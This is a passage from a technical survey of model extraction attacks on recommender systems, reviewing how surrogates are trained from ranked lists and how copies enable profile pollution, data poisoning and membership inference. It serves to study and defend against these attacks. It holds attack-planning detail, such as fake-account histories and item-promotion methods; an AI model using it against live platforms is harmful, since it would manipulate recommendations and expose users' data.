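The weight μ lies between 0 and 1. The stated reason for keeping the pairwise part is that matching the distributions alone can disturb the order of neighbouring items. Another reason seems to be that the KL part covers only listed items, so it can't push down an unlisted item that scores too high, such as item 5 in the example.

The experiments used α = 0.97 and a temperature of 0.5, so the probability declines gently down the list. On a top-100 list, the first item gets 3.3% of the probability, the tenth 2.1% and the last 0.5%. On the three-item list above, the shares are 35%, 33% and 31%. At the same temperature, the surrogate's scores of 2.2, 1.5 and 1.8 give shares of 59%, 15% and 26%. The KL part would therefore lower item 1's score relative to the other two, even though item 1 already passes both of its pairwise comparisons.

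The two parts of the loss therefore conflict, and the weight μ sets the balance between them. If both distributions use the same temperature, they match only when the surrogate's first two scores differ by 0.03, but the pairwise part keeps pushing those scores apart until they differ by at least 0.5 on Steam or 0.75 on MovieLens.

For NARM on MovieLens-1M, Agreement@10 rose by about 10% and Agreement@1 by about 18% as α went from 0.7 to 0.97, which puts less emphasis on the top of the list. These results don't fit well with the framework's justification from psychology, which is that the surrogate should emphasise the top of the list because people pay most attention to it. A simpler explanation is that at α = 0.7, all items below about tenth place get nearly the same probability, so the KL part carries almost no information about the order of the other 90 items.

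The invented probabilities are also the same for every list, so at best they are a sensible guess about which positions matter.

The table shows Agreement@10 for the pairwise loss, as the 2021 and 2026 papers report it, and for the combined loss.

| Dataset and model | Pairwise (2021) | Pairwise (2026) | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens-1M, NARM | 0.747 | 0.747 | 0.757 |
| MovieLens-1M, SASRec | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.724 |
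| MovieLens-1M, BERT4Rec | 0.593 | 0.581 | 0.631 |
| Steam, NARM | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.763 |
| Steam, SASRec | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.782 |
| Steam, BERT4Rec | 0.667 | 0.607 | 0.721 |
| Beauty, NARM | 0.425 | 0.381 | 0.468 |
| Beauty, SASRec | 0.357 | 0.423 | 0.433 |
| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 0.291 | 0.342 | 0.362 |

The combined loss scores higher than both sets of pairwise results in every row, with an average gain of 0.053 over each. But the comparison is questionable for NARM and SASRec on MovieLens and Steam, where the two papers' pairwise results are identical to three decimals on all four reported measures, even though the target models' scores differ slightly. The 2026 figures for these cases were probably taken from the older paper, in which case the gains were calculated between copies of different target models.

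For BERT4Rec on Steam, only Agreement@10 differs among the four measures, at 0.607 instead of 0.667. If this is a typo, the gain in that row shrinks from 0.114 to 0.054.

The 2026 paper also reports a 23% improvement on sparse data. This figure comes only from NARM on the Beauty dataset, and it falls to 10% when measured against the 0.425 that Yue and colleagues published. For the other two architectures on Beauty, the improvements are 2% and 6%.

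A comparison with ME-MIA, an earlier attack that also uses a pairwise loss, is probably more reliable. In the same experiments, ME-MIA averaged 0.595 across the nine cases, 0.032 less than the combined loss. Emphasising the top of the list seems to help, though by less than the headline figure.

### Combining stolen data with a competitor's data

An attacker who copies a collaborative filtering model has to learn a vector for each user as well as each item. Zhu and colleagues have this attacker combine the stolen tenth of the target's data with a competitor's records, which they call auxiliary data. Their full attack has four steps:

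1. Train a separate model on the auxiliary data and keep its item vectors.
2. Set up the surrogate with random user and item vectors.
3. Train the surrogate on the stolen part of the target's data, so that items a user chose score higher than items the user didn't choose.
4. Request the target's lists for those users and fine-tune the surrogate on them.

In steps 3 and 4, each item's vector is a blend of the surrogate's own vector and the auxiliary one. The proportions depend on the user. Write p for the user's vector, q_s for the surrogate's item vector and q_a for the auxiliary one. A small neural layer computes a weight for each of the two:

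$$a_s = w^{T}\mathrm{ReLU}(p \odot q_s)+b, \qquad a_a = w^{T}\mathrm{ReLU}(p \odot q_a)+b$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the vectors number by number, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer learns w and b during training. The blended vector is

$$q = \frac{e^{a_s}q_s + e^{a_a}q_a}{e^{a_s}+e^{a_a}}$$

and the score is the inner product of p and q. This is a simple form of attention, a technique in which a model learns how much weight to give each of its inputs.

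Zhu and colleagues also tried starting the surrogate from the auxiliary vectors and training it as usual, but this worked badly. Averaged over nine combinations of dataset and target, agreement was 0.576 with this method, 0.595 without any auxiliary data, and 0.736 with attention. One possible reason is that ordinary training overwrites the starting vectors, whereas the attention method keeps the auxiliary vectors fixed and lets the user vectors adapt to them.

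The "stealing function" is the loss used in step 4. Like the pairwise loss of 2021, it has one part that compares neighbouring items in the list and one that compares listed items with unlisted ones. The part for unlisted items is a hinge loss with a margin of 0.5. For neighbouring items, Zhu and colleagues use the Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) loss, −ln σ(d), where d is the higher-ranked item's score minus the lower-ranked item's and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the six-item example, item 1 leads item 2 by 0.7. The hinge loss for this pair is zero, but the BPR loss is still 0.40, so training would widen the gap.

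Zhu and colleagues tested all four ways of assigning the hinge and BPR losses to the two parts and concluded that the choice hardly matters. With the full attack on MovieLens-1M, agreement ranged from 0.639 to 0.651 for one target and from 0.436 to 0.443 for another, but the difference for the third, from 0.503 to 0.563, isn't negligible.

MovieLens is also a poor dataset for this test, because the target's lists contribute little to the copy there. The table shows agreement over lists of 50 items, averaged over three target models, for attackers with different resources. It uses Zhu and colleagues' abbreviations.

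| What the attacker has | MovieLens-1M | Ta-feng | Steam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth of the target's data (PTD) | 0.379 | 0.526 | 0.549 |
| The same, plus the target's lists (PTQ) | 0.387 | 0.678 | 0.719 |
| The same, plus auxiliary data (PTA) | 0.532 | 0.572 | 0.822 |
| All three (PTAQ) | 0.551 | 0.696 | 0.962 |

On MovieLens, the lists raise agreement by less than 0.02 with or without auxiliary data. The surrogate resembles the target mainly because the attacker trained a similar recommender on similar data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MovieLens users have rated so many films that the lists add little. On Ta-feng, the grocery dataset, the lists contribute much more than the auxiliary data.

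The loss matters more when the attacker learns only from lists. Zhu and colleagues adapted the 2021 method by giving it the stolen users' lists but not their choices. The copy's agreement with one MovieLens target ranged from 0.211 to 0.273 depending on the stealing function. In Zhang and Liu's few-shot attack on sequential recommenders, changing the loss brought only a small gain, while better histories brought a much larger one. An attacker should probably improve the queries before the loss.

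The auxiliary data in these experiments are unusually good. Zhu and colleagues split each dataset in half at random, used one half to train the target, and gave the attacker the other half as auxiliary data. This second half stands in for a competitor's data, but it comes from the same site's customers and is ten times as large as the data the attacker stole. The auxiliary data still helped when the researchers reduced the share of items common to both halves to as little as 10%. Even then, the remaining records came from the same kind of user, which a real competitor couldn't count on.

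### Choosing the surrogate's architecture

An attacker who doesn't know how the target works has to choose an architecture for the copy. Yue and colleagues tried every pairing of NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec as target and copy. Average Agreement@10 was 0.597 for NARM copies, 0.548 for SASRec copies and 0.471 for BERT4Rec copies.

The average was 0.574 in the nine tests where the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. An attacker who always used NARM would therefore have done slightly better than one who knew the target's architecture and matched it. By these figures, keeping the architecture secret gives an operator very little protection.

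Zhao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with LLM4MEA. In their experiments, copies were best when their architecture matched the target's, and they advise operators to keep the architecture confidential. They also found no general advantage for NARM. With matching architectures and no real data, SASRec averaged 0.746 over Beauty, Games and Steam, compared with 0.698 for NARM and 0.646 for BERT4Rec.

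Both teams used the same three architectures and essentially the same loss. They used different queries, partly different datasets and different ways of evaluating the surrogate during training, and any of these could explain the disagreement. NARM may have led in 2021 because it was easier to train on autoregressive histories with that procedure. Either way, an operator can't rely on keeping its architecture secret, because an attacker can train several surrogates on the same answers and keep the one that best predicts a few lists set aside for testing. This takes more computing time but no extra queries.

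For collaborative filtering, Zhu and colleagues also found that the plain BPR model, which scores items by the inner product of a user vector and an item vector, copied best regardless of the target. They tested this only on MovieLens-1M, with three targets.

A different team, also Wang and colleagues, studied how the surrogate's architecture affects extraction and found that graph convolutions, the repeated averaging over neighbours that LightGCN uses, worked best. Their attack, DBGRME, therefore uses a graph-convolution surrogate, with a generator supplying the invented interactions. The surrogate is designed to avoid overfitting, which here means learning peculiarities of the invented data that don't apply to real users.

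Graph convolutions plausibly suit this task because invented data leave many items with few interactions. A plain BPR model learns such an item's vector from those interactions alone, while a graph model also uses information about the users who chose the item and the other items they chose. The vectors of rare items can therefore draw on data about common ones.

The 17.4% improvement mentioned earlier is over PTQ, which has the target's lists but no auxiliary data. Beating PTQ without any real data is notable because collaborative filtering had seemed to require some. It is unclear from the abstract what measure the 17.4% refers to, or whether it is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points.

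The comparison also does not show whether DBGRME would beat an attacker with auxiliary data. In Zhu and colleagues' tests against a BPR model on MovieLens, auxiliary data raised agreement from 0.511 to 0.651, a relative gain of 27%. The 17.4% improvement was measured in attacks on LightGCN, which is also a graph-convolution model, so part of it may come from matching the target's architecture.

Such an attack would also be harder to carry out on a live service than an attack on a sequential recommender, because the attacker would have to register the invented users, make their choices through the site, and wait for the operator to include those users in the model.

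## What makes recommenders easy or hard to copy

The attacks described so far all worked to some degree, but their success doesn't show that recommenders are easier to copy than other models. Yue and colleagues argue that sequential recommenders have distinct vulnerabilities because of how they learn, but concede that the obstacles an attacker faces can make these systems look fairly safe.

### A model that supplies its own queries

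A recommender takes items and returns items, so an attacker can feed its answers back as queries, as autoregressive generation does. This does not work on an image classifier, which takes a picture but returns a label. Yue and colleagues attribute the recommender's weakness to training it to predict each item from the ones before it.

Their results don't fit that explanation well. BERT4Rec learns by filling in hidden items instead of predicting the next one, so autoregressive histories should help least against it. On MovieLens-1M and Steam, however, compared with random histories, they raised its Agreement@10 by an average of 0.141, against 0.146 for SASRec and 0.111 for NARM. On Beauty, BERT4Rec gained the most of the three, although its score with random histories there was suspiciously low. BERT4Rec was the hardest of the three to copy on every dataset, but this was also true with random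 histories.

A recommender can probably be copied because it returns plausible next choices, however it learned to do so, and every useful recommender has to do that. Non-sequential models are vulnerable too, since Wang and colleagues copied LightGCN without real data in their DBGRME attack.

The argument also overstates how much the attacker gains, since random histories produce about as good a recommender.

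### Open catalogues and private histories

A shop has to show its products, so an attacker can find out which items exist, and any sequence of them is a valid query. Customers' histories are much harder to obtain. Zhang and Chen point out that visitors to YouTube, TikTok and BBC News can't see what other people watched or read. On Amazon and Shopee, a review links one customer to one product but doesn't show what else that customer bought. An attacker could crawl the site for such traces, but this is very slow and may yield poor data. Private histories hinder attackers who need some real data, but they don't stop a data-free attack.

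The operator also has to serve new customers, and would lose sales by turning away everyone with unusual tastes. Zhang and Chen add that real behaviour is so irregular that an operator can hardly tell an odd query from an ordinary one. Some defences for classifiers look for queries unlike the training data, but it is unclear how to define that for a sequence of purchases.

A single repetitive purchase history is weak evidence of an attack, because a real customer might well buy the same shampoo five times. But if thousands of new accounts favour the same few products, the pattern shows up in the totals. Wang and colleagues found such a skew when they developed Sim4Rec. The operator has the real histories, so it could measure how far a group of accounts diverges from them, as Zhao and colleagues did for generated data, though it would first have to work out which accounts belong together.

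Some attack researchers also doubt that an attacker can query a recommender freely. Zhu and colleagues call it unreasonable to assume that an attacker can make a large number of queries, and Sim4Rec says that attackers must limit their queries to avoid notice.

### How much one list can reveal

A ranked list can contain far more information than a class label. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A choice among M equally likely answers carries log₂ M bits. The first place in a list of k items from a catalogue of m can go to any of m items, the second to any of the remaining m − 1, and so on, which gives a maximum of

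$$\log_2\frac{m!}{(m-k)!}=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\log_2(m-i)$$

| Answer | Maximum information |
| --- | --- |
| One label out of 1,000 classes | 10 bits |
| Top 10 of 3,416 films, in order | 117 bits |
| Top 100 of 3,416 films, order unknown | 647 bits |
| Top 100 of 3,416 films, in order | 1,170 bits |
| Top 100 of 54,542 beauty products, in order | 1,570 bits |

The films are those of MovieLens-1M. By this count, one top-100 list could tell an attacker as much as 117 labels.

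This is only an upper bound, because it treats every possible list as equally likely. Real lists are much more predictable, because the same popular films keep coming up and films of one kind tend to appear together. An attacker who has seen a few thousand lists can guess much of the next one, and learns only from the rest. For example, BERT4Rec's lists on Beauty hardly changed when researchers shuffled the history, so a second query with the same items in a different order would have added very little.

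The size of the model also suggests that the lists are redundant. With 64 numbers per film and 32 bits per number, the item vectors of a MovieLens-1M model take up about 7 million bits. If each list supplied 1,170 new bits, some 6,000 lists would contain that much information. Yue and colleagues collected about a million lists, but their best MovieLens copy agreed with its target on only 75% of the top ten. Either most of those bits were redundant or the training made poor use of them. Of the three datasets they used, Beauty has the highest bound but was the hardest to copy.

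The comparison with classifiers also depends on what the classifier returns. The figure of 10 bits applies when it returns only a label. A classifier that returns 1,000 probabilities reveals far more, while a recommender's ranked list shows only the order of the scores. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* calls top-k lists an information bottleneck, though one that attackers have found ways around. Recommenders therefore seem more exposed than classifiers that return only labels and less exposed than those that return all their probabilities.

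### Data from other platforms

To copy a text classifier, an attacker can query it with sentences from Wikipedia, because both use the same words. Yue and colleagues mention earlier work that extracted language models with such text, or with random strings of words. Recommenders have no common vocabulary, since an item number from a film site does not identify the same item at a game store. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider public datasets unsuitable for copying sequential recommenders.

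This protection is weaker where platforms offer the same items. Zhang and Chen describe an attack that copies user profiles from one platform to another, such as from eBay to Amazon. Their attack manipulates recommendations, but the same overlap in products would let an attacker query a target with realistic histories. Zhu and colleagues also found that a competitor's records greatly improved some of their copies, although this auxiliary data came from the same site as the target's data.

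A bookshop's recommender is probably more vulnerable to model extraction than a video site's. Competing bookshops sell many of the same books, so an attacker can match books across shops by title. Videos that users upload to only one site have no counterpart elsewhere.

### Sparse data

All three architectures were harder to copy on Beauty than on the other datasets, and Yue and colleagues suspected its sparsity was the reason. To test this, they kept only users and products with at least k interactions, trained new target models on the remaining data, and copied them with 5,000 autoregressive histories. The table shows Agreement@10, and its first row is the main test on the ordinary Beauty data.

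| Minimum interactions | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Beauty data | 0.425 | 0.357 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 0.559 | 0.651 | 0.561 |
| 6 | 0.614 | 0.744 | 0.652 |
| 7 | 0.726 | 0.782 | 0.682 |
| 8 | 0.690 | 0.791 | 0.717 |

Agreement rose at nearly every step. For SASRec, it rose from 0.651 to 0.791 as the minimum increased from five to eight, and going from the ordinary data to a minimum of five raised it even more. The targets also improved. Over the same range of five to eight, the SASRec target's Recall@10 rose from 0.514 to 0.675 on the lenient test against 100 random items.

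The filter also removes products, so the same 5,000 histories cover the remaining catalogue more thoroughly. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of density.

Density is also a poor predictor of which datasets' recommenders are easier to copy. Steam is about fifty times sparser than MovieLens-1M, yet its targets were slightly easier to copy. The average number of interactions per item fits the results better. The table shows Agreement@10 for autoregressive histories, averaged over the three architectures.

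| Dataset | Density | Interactions per item | Yue and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens-1M | 4.84% | 293 | 0.667 | not tested |
| Steam | 0.10% | 323 | 0.697 | 0.747 |
| Amazon Games | 0.04% | 12 | not tested | 0.561 |
| Amazon Beauty | 0.02% | 6.5 | 0.358 | 0.387 |

A plausible reason is that a model learns an item's vector from the interactions that involve it. If only six customers bought a product, the target has little data on it, and its place in a list may be close to arbitrary. The surrogate can memorise an arbitrary order but can't infer it from a broader pattern. Four datasets are too few to tell whether this explanation is right, and they also differ in other ways, including the length of their histories.

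Much of Beauty's apparent resistance to copying comes from the attacker's choice of queries. When Zhao and colleagues trained surrogates on a limited set of real histories, the copies scored 0.784 on Steam and 0.688 on Beauty, a gap about a quarter the size of the one in the table. With random histories, the scores on the two datasets were almost equal.

Beauty is also the hardest dataset in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, but that attack uses autoregressive histories too, so its results don't show how well Beauty would resist better queries. An operator with a sparse catalogue therefore can't rely on sparsity for protection.

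### Larger budgets and longer lists

Yue and colleagues found that agreement rises quickly as the query budget grows and then levels off. How soon it levels off seems to depend on the target. Sim4Rec ran the same autoregressive attack with 1,000 histories instead of 5,000, and its Agreement@10 is the first number in each pair in the table.

| Dataset | NARM, 1,000 / 5,000 | SASRec, 1,000 / 5,000 |
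| --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.689 / 0.747 | 0.502 / 0.662 |
| Steam | 0.611 / 0.722 | 0.502 / 0.702 |
| Beauty | 0.364 / 0.425 | 0.125 / 0.357 |

With a fifth of the budget, the NARM copies reached 85% to 92% of the agreement they had with the full budget. The SASRec copies lost much more, and on Beauty the full budget nearly tripled their score. The two teams trained their own targets and prepared the Steam data slightly differently, so small differences in the table mean little, but the contrast between NARM and SASRec is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

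A query limit would therefore do little to protect a NARM running on dense data and considerably more to protect a SASRec. Better attacks weaken this protection. In a test on Beauty that used a NARM surrogate to copy a SASRec target with only 500 histories, the older methods scored close to zero, while Sim4Rec reached 0.109, which is still a very poor copy.

The length of the recommendation list matters too. Zhao and colleagues varied it from 10 to 200 items in attacks on a NARM model trained on the Beauty dataset, and found that longer lists produced surrogates that recommended better and agreed more with the target. They note that users rarely browse such long lists, so an operator could shorten them as a defence.

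By the earlier formula, the maximum information in a Beauty list grows from 157 bits at 10 items to about 3,150 at 200. But list length also affects the queries in the experiment, because the attacker picks the next item of each fake history from the list. A longer list offers more choice and brings more of the catalogue into the queries. To separate the two effects, researchers could generate the histories once and then train surrogates on shortened versions of the recorded lists.

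Most published attacks use top-100 lists. A shop page might show ten or twenty recommendations at a time, although a visitor can often scroll for more. An attacker who gets only ten items per query would probably do worse than these results suggest.

### From a test interface to a live platform

In the experiments, the attacker submits a list of item numbers and gets back the top 100 items from a single model that never changes. Large platforms usually work differently.

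Large recommender systems tend to work in two stages. A fast model first retrieves a few hundred candidates from the whole catalogue, and a slower one then ranks them. If an item is missing from the final list, the attacker can't tell whether the first model missed it or the second ranked it too low. This may not matter much, because the attacker's surrogate model only has to reproduce the final list. But a small model such as NARM might not be able to imitate two larger ones, and the published experiments don't test this.

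The ranking may also depend on the time of day, the visitor's location or the device. Two accounts with identical histories could then get different lists, and the difference would be noise in the surrogate's training data. An attacker can reduce the problem by sending every query from the same place and kind of device, but the copy may then be accurate only for visitors in that situation.

Business rules also complicate copying, because a shop may remove out-of-stock products, insert paid placements, or limit how many items from one brand appear together. The usual training losses are based on the assumption that a higher-ranked item has a higher score, which these changes can make false. Whether this hurts the attacker depends on the goal. An attacker who wants to predict what the site will show needs to copy the rules too, while one who wants the underlying model has to separate the rules'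 effects from the model's own ranking.

Platforms also retrain their models, sometimes every day. At one request per second, 250,000 lists take almost three days to collect, so the first and last lists could come from different versions of the target. The attacker would then be copying a mixture of models, and the copy would become outdated as new items arrived.

The size of the catalogue may be the greatest obstacle to copying a recommender. By the coupon collector's formula, covering 90% of a catalogue of ten million items takes about 23 million random draws, or about 460,000 histories of 50 items. An attacker could copy just one category instead. Size can also help the attacker, because a platform with hundreds of millions of users has plenty of data on its popular items, and the experiments suggest that such items are easier to copy.

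Building the histories also takes work. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker can interact with the target only through clicks, but their experiments query a local model directly. On a live site, each new history needs an account or browser session without earlier activity. This is easier to get on sites that recommend to visitors who haven't logged in, because clearing the browser's cookies may be enough to start again, and much harder on sites that require a phone number for each account.

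Fake activity can get into the records of live services. Yue and colleagues cite earlier work that inserted fake views into users' logs on YouTube, Amazon and Google Search. But no published extraction study seems to have measured how many recommendation lists an outsider can collect from a commercial service before the operator intervenes, or to have extracted a complete commercial recommender.

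The closest case may be an earlier attack that Zhang and Chen describe. It trains its surrogate on ranked lists crawled from platforms' websites, using the similarity between items and no information about users. Such a surrogate can learn which products a site treats as related, but not how the site adapts its recommendations to a customer's history.

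## What a copied recommender is used for

An attacker can run a surrogate as a recommender, but most research treats it as a tool for something else, such as making the target promote a particular item or finding out whose data was used to train the target.

### Running the copy as a service

A competitor with a good copy gets the benefit of the target's behavioural data without collecting any. Yue and colleagues' copies recommended nearly as well as their targets on average, but the results varied a lot. On the Beauty dataset, the NARM copy kept 73% of its target's Recall@10, while the SASRec copy scored slightly higher than its target.

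These figures come from the lenient test against 100 random items, so they don't measure how well a copy would pick ten products from the whole catalogue.

A copied recommender covers only the target's catalogue, so it is of little use to a competitor that offers different items. The extraction papers measure how well the copy recommends on test data but don't run it as a service, so its commercial value is largely untested.

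### Adding items to one user's history

In a profile pollution attack, the attacker adds items to a real user's history so that the target recommends a chosen item to that user. A sequential recommender computes its list from the current history, so the attack works without retraining. The attacker needs a way to write to the user's history. Yue and colleagues assume that malware on the user's device provides one, and study only which items to add.

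Finding those items by trial and error on the target would be very slow. Steam's catalogue allows about 170 million ordered pairs of games, and the attacker would learn nothing from most attempts. If the promoted game isn't in the top-100 list, the attacker can't tell whether an added item moved it from 12,000th place to 200th or had no effect.

The surrogate solves both problems, because the attacker can read its scores and compute its gradients. A gradient measures how the promoted item's score would change if each number in an added item's vector changed slightly. The attacker uses it to adjust the vector and raise the score. The adjusted vector usually doesn't belong to any real item, so the attacker looks for real items with similar vectors and tries those on the surrogate. This method adapts a technique for fooling image classifiers and requires no further queries to the target.

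The plan can work on the target because the surrogate learned from the target's lists which items tend to follow which. An added item that raises the promoted item's score in the surrogate should therefore raise it in the target too, unless the effect comes from a peculiarity of the surrogate.

Yue and colleagues added ten items to each MovieLens-1M history and two to each Steam or Beauty history. On Steam, the promoted items' mean NDCG@10 across the three target architectures rose from 0.070 to 0.381. SASRec was the easiest to manipulate on the two sparse datasets. The promoted items' average NDCG@10 on those datasets rose from 0.071 to 0.571 for SASRec and from 0.068 to 0.286 for NARM.

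These scores also come from the lenient test, so they overstate how often users would see the promoted item. An NDCG of 0.381 corresponds to roughly fifth place among 101 items, and a game could rank that high without entering the target's top-100 list. The score is also an average, and the attack probably worked very well for some users but did little for many others.

To measure how well the attack carries over from the surrogate to the target, Yue and colleagues also planned it using the target's own weights. For NARM, the attack planned on the surrogate was 94.8% as strong as the one planned on the target on MovieLens-1M, 66.2% on Steam and 55.6% on Beauty. They link the decline to sparser data, which makes the target harder to copy.

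Agreement between the models explains only part of this decline. The NARM copies had almost the same Agreement@10 on MovieLens-1M and Steam, at 0.747 and 0.722, but the attack carried over much better on MovieLens-1M, possibly because it added ten items there and only two on Steam, which left more room for error.

### Fake users and the next retraining

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker creates fake users and waits for the operator to retrain the target on data that includes them. The fake histories pair the promoted item with items that the surrogate rates as unlikely to appear alongside it. The attacker wants the retrained model to recommend the promoted item after almost any other item.

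Yue and colleagues added one fake user for every 100 real ones, or 60 on MovieLens-1M, 3,345 on Steam and 402 on Beauty. The table compares the results with those of profile pollution, using the promoted items' NDCG@10 averaged over the three target architectures. "Popular" items are the most popular fifth of the catalogue, and "rare" items are the least popular fifth.

| Promoted items | Before | Profile pollution | Data poisoning |
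| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens-1M, popular | 0.207 | 0.979 | 0.256 |
| MovieLens-1M, middle | 0.036 | 0.893 | 0.056 |
| MovieLens-1M, rare | 0.007 | 0.740 | 0.022 |
| Steam, popular | 0.317 | 0.770 | 0.341 |
| Steam, middle | 0.011 | 0.359 | 0.020 |
| Steam, rare | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.004 |
| Beauty, popular | 0.256 | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Beauty, middle | 0.027 | 0.256 | 0.220 |
| Beauty, rare | 0.004 | 0.189 | 0.119 |

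Poisoning was weaker than profile pollution in every row. The comparison somewhat favours profile pollution, which promoted one item at a time and tailored the additions to each user, whereas the fake users in the poisoning attack promoted 25 items at once.

Yue and colleagues report that poisoning raised the scores of popular items by 30.8%, moderately popular items by over 300% and rare items by over 1,000%, and conclude that poisoning helps less popular items more. But the large percentages come mostly from the Beauty dataset and from very low starting scores. For moderately popular items, the gain was 57% on MovieLens-1M and 85% on Steam. An item placed at random among the 101 would score about 0.045 on average, so rare games on Steam still scored far below chance after the attack.

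Poisoning also depends less on how good the copy is. Attacks planned on the surrogate worked about as well as attacks planned on the target, which Yue and colleagues take as a sign that the method of writing fake histories may be what limits the attacks.

### Less conspicuous pollution

Items chosen only by gradient can look out of place in a user's history. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* therefore also scores each candidate by how often it appears with the promoted item. On MovieLens-1M, the attack promoted items about 2.4% better than the strongest earlier method.

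Most of that gain seems to come from the better copy. For BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M, the paper's new distillation loss raised the attack's score from 0.817 to 0.837, while the more plausible items raised it only to 0.819. The plausible items are mainly meant to avoid detection, but the evidence that they do is a single user's history. In that history, the older method added the promoted film, *Montana*, three times, and the new one added it twice. But the new method also repeated two other films, so its 11 additions included only eight different films, against the older method's nine.

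The co-occurrence scores come from historical logs, which a data-free attacker doesn't have. Such an attacker might be able to use product categories or a shop's "bought together" suggestions instead.

*Potent but Stealthy* (Su, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presents CREAT, an attack that replaces items in existing histories instead of adding new ones. It changes one or two items in 10% of the training histories and takes effect when the operator retrains the model. CREAT uses reinforcement learning to choose which items to replace with the promoted one. The learning procedure rewards placing the promoted item among dissimilar items, which teaches the target model to recommend it in many contexts. It also limits how far the altered history may drift from the original.

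For a BERT4Rec trained on MovieLens-1M, CREAT raised the promoted item's HR@10 from 0.013 to 0.149, compared with 0.107 for the best alternative. On Beauty, CREAT reached an HR@10 of 0.260, while no other method exceeded 0.011. Among the least popular Beauty items, it raised HR@10 from zero to 0.200 for BERT4Rec, but only to 0.010 for NARM.

Su and colleagues also tested a form of training designed to resist profile pollution. It reduced CREAT's HR@10 by about 27% and that of the other attacks by at least 39%. This suggests that small, well-placed changes are harder to defend against, but it doesn't show that they would escape a detector. Limiting drift to conceal the attack also weakened it, since removing the limit made the attack stronger in all four tests.

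CREAT needs write access to many real accounts. On MovieLens-1M, it needs 10% of users, or 604 people, whereas the earlier poisoning attack needed 60 fake accounts. Su and colleagues also gave the attacker direct access to the target model. They argue that a surrogate could replace it because extraction attacks work well, but they didn't test this, so their results don't show how much weaker the attack would be if it were planned on a copy.

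### Finding out whose data the target learned from

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular person's data were in a model's training set. The answer can be sensitive in itself, for example if the operator trained the recommender on data from people with a certain illness. People can also use the test to check whether a company trained on their data without permission.

The attacker doesn't know who is in the target's training data, and so has no labelled examples to learn from. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) get around this with a shadow recommender, which the attacker trains on other people's data. The attacker chooses who goes into the shadow recommender's training set, so they can label every user as a member or non-member.

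The attacker represents each user by the average vector of the items in that user's history minus the average vector of the items the system recommends. For members, the recommendations tend to be closer to the history. The attacker trains a small neural network on the shadow recommender to tell members from non-members, then applies it to users of the target. The attacker needs both the user's history and the target's recommendations for that user.

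Unlike a surrogate, which learns from the target's answers, a shadow recommender learns from separate user data. The attack works only if the shadow recommender behaves like the target. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets and three recommendation algorithms. They report the AUC, the chance that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The table shows their average results, grouped by what the attacker has.

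| What the attacker has | Average AUC | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar data and the same algorithm | 0.910 | 0.775 to 0.998 |
| Similar data, different algorithm | 0.764 | 0.494 to 0.976 |
| Data from a different dataset | 0.541 | 0.413 to 0.747 |

Without similar data, the attack averages 0.541, which is barely better than guessing, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as strong in most cases even then.

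The strong results also depend on what their recommenders show non-members. Members get personalised recommendations, while every non-member gets the most popular items, so the test can work partly by detecting a generic list. When Zhang and colleagues gave non-members a random selection from a larger pool of popular items, the AUC for one neural recommender fell from 0.987 to 0.576. Shortening the lists from 100 items to 20 also lowered the AUC, from 0.998 to 0.764 in one test on MovieLens-1M.

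A sequential recommender personalises its list for anyone who supplies a history, so an attacker couldn't identify non-members by looking for generic lists. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed an attack for this case in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Sequential Recommender Systems*. According to Zhang and Liu, the attack builds a surrogate model and a shadow model to decide whether a user's history was in the training data. ME-MIA, one of the extraction methods compared earlier, comes from this paper.

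Extraction plausibly helps here because it gives the attacker a model that behaves like the target, with scores the attacker can read. This should reduce the loss from guessing the wrong algorithm, which was large in the 2021 experiments.

Preventing extraction wouldn't necessarily protect users' privacy, though. *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* presents attacks on recommenders that don't need a shadow model at all.

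### Why accuracy doesn't measure the threat

A surrogate's accuracy is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Yue and colleagues' three Steam copies had nearly the same Recall@10, between 0.793 and 0.806, but profile pollution raised the promoted items' average NDCG@10 to 0.234 for BERT4Rec, 0.378 for NARM and 0.532 for SASRec. Some of this difference must arise because some targets are easier to manipulate than others.

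A poor copy can still be enough to plan an attack. On Beauty, the BERT4Rec copy agreed with its target on only 29% of the top ten, yet the attack planned on it doubled the score of popular promoted items, from 0.260 to 0.521. The attack planned on the NARM copy on Beauty, whose Recall@10 was over a quarter lower than its target's, raised the score of popular items from 0.261 to 0.650 but achieved nothing for rare items. To promote one item, a copy only has to predict how the target's ranking of that item will respond to a few additions, even if it ranks much of the catalogue badly.

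A defence that makes copies recommend badly may stop a competitor from reusing them without stopping someone who wants to manipulate the target. This matters for Gradient-based Ranking Optimization, whose tests measure copies' HR and NDCG. To test whether a defence also prevents manipulation, researchers would have to use copies of the defended model to plan attacks, run those attacks against the model, and compare their strength with that of attacks planned on the model itself. Comparing them only with attacks on an undefended target could mislead, because the defence may also change how easily the target can be manipulated.

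## How gradient-based defences work when a model returns probabilities

Gradient-based defences began with image classifiers that return a probability for every class. An ordinary user reads these probabilities, while an attacker trains a surrogate model on them. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) therefore changes the probabilities in ways that matter little to the user but disrupt the surrogate's training.

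### The defender's problem contains the attacker's

Whatever answers the target gives, the attacker will train the best surrogate those answers allow, and the defender has to plan for that surrogate. Zhang and Chen treat this as a problem on two levels. With θ and φ again standing for the weights of the target and the surrogate, it comes to

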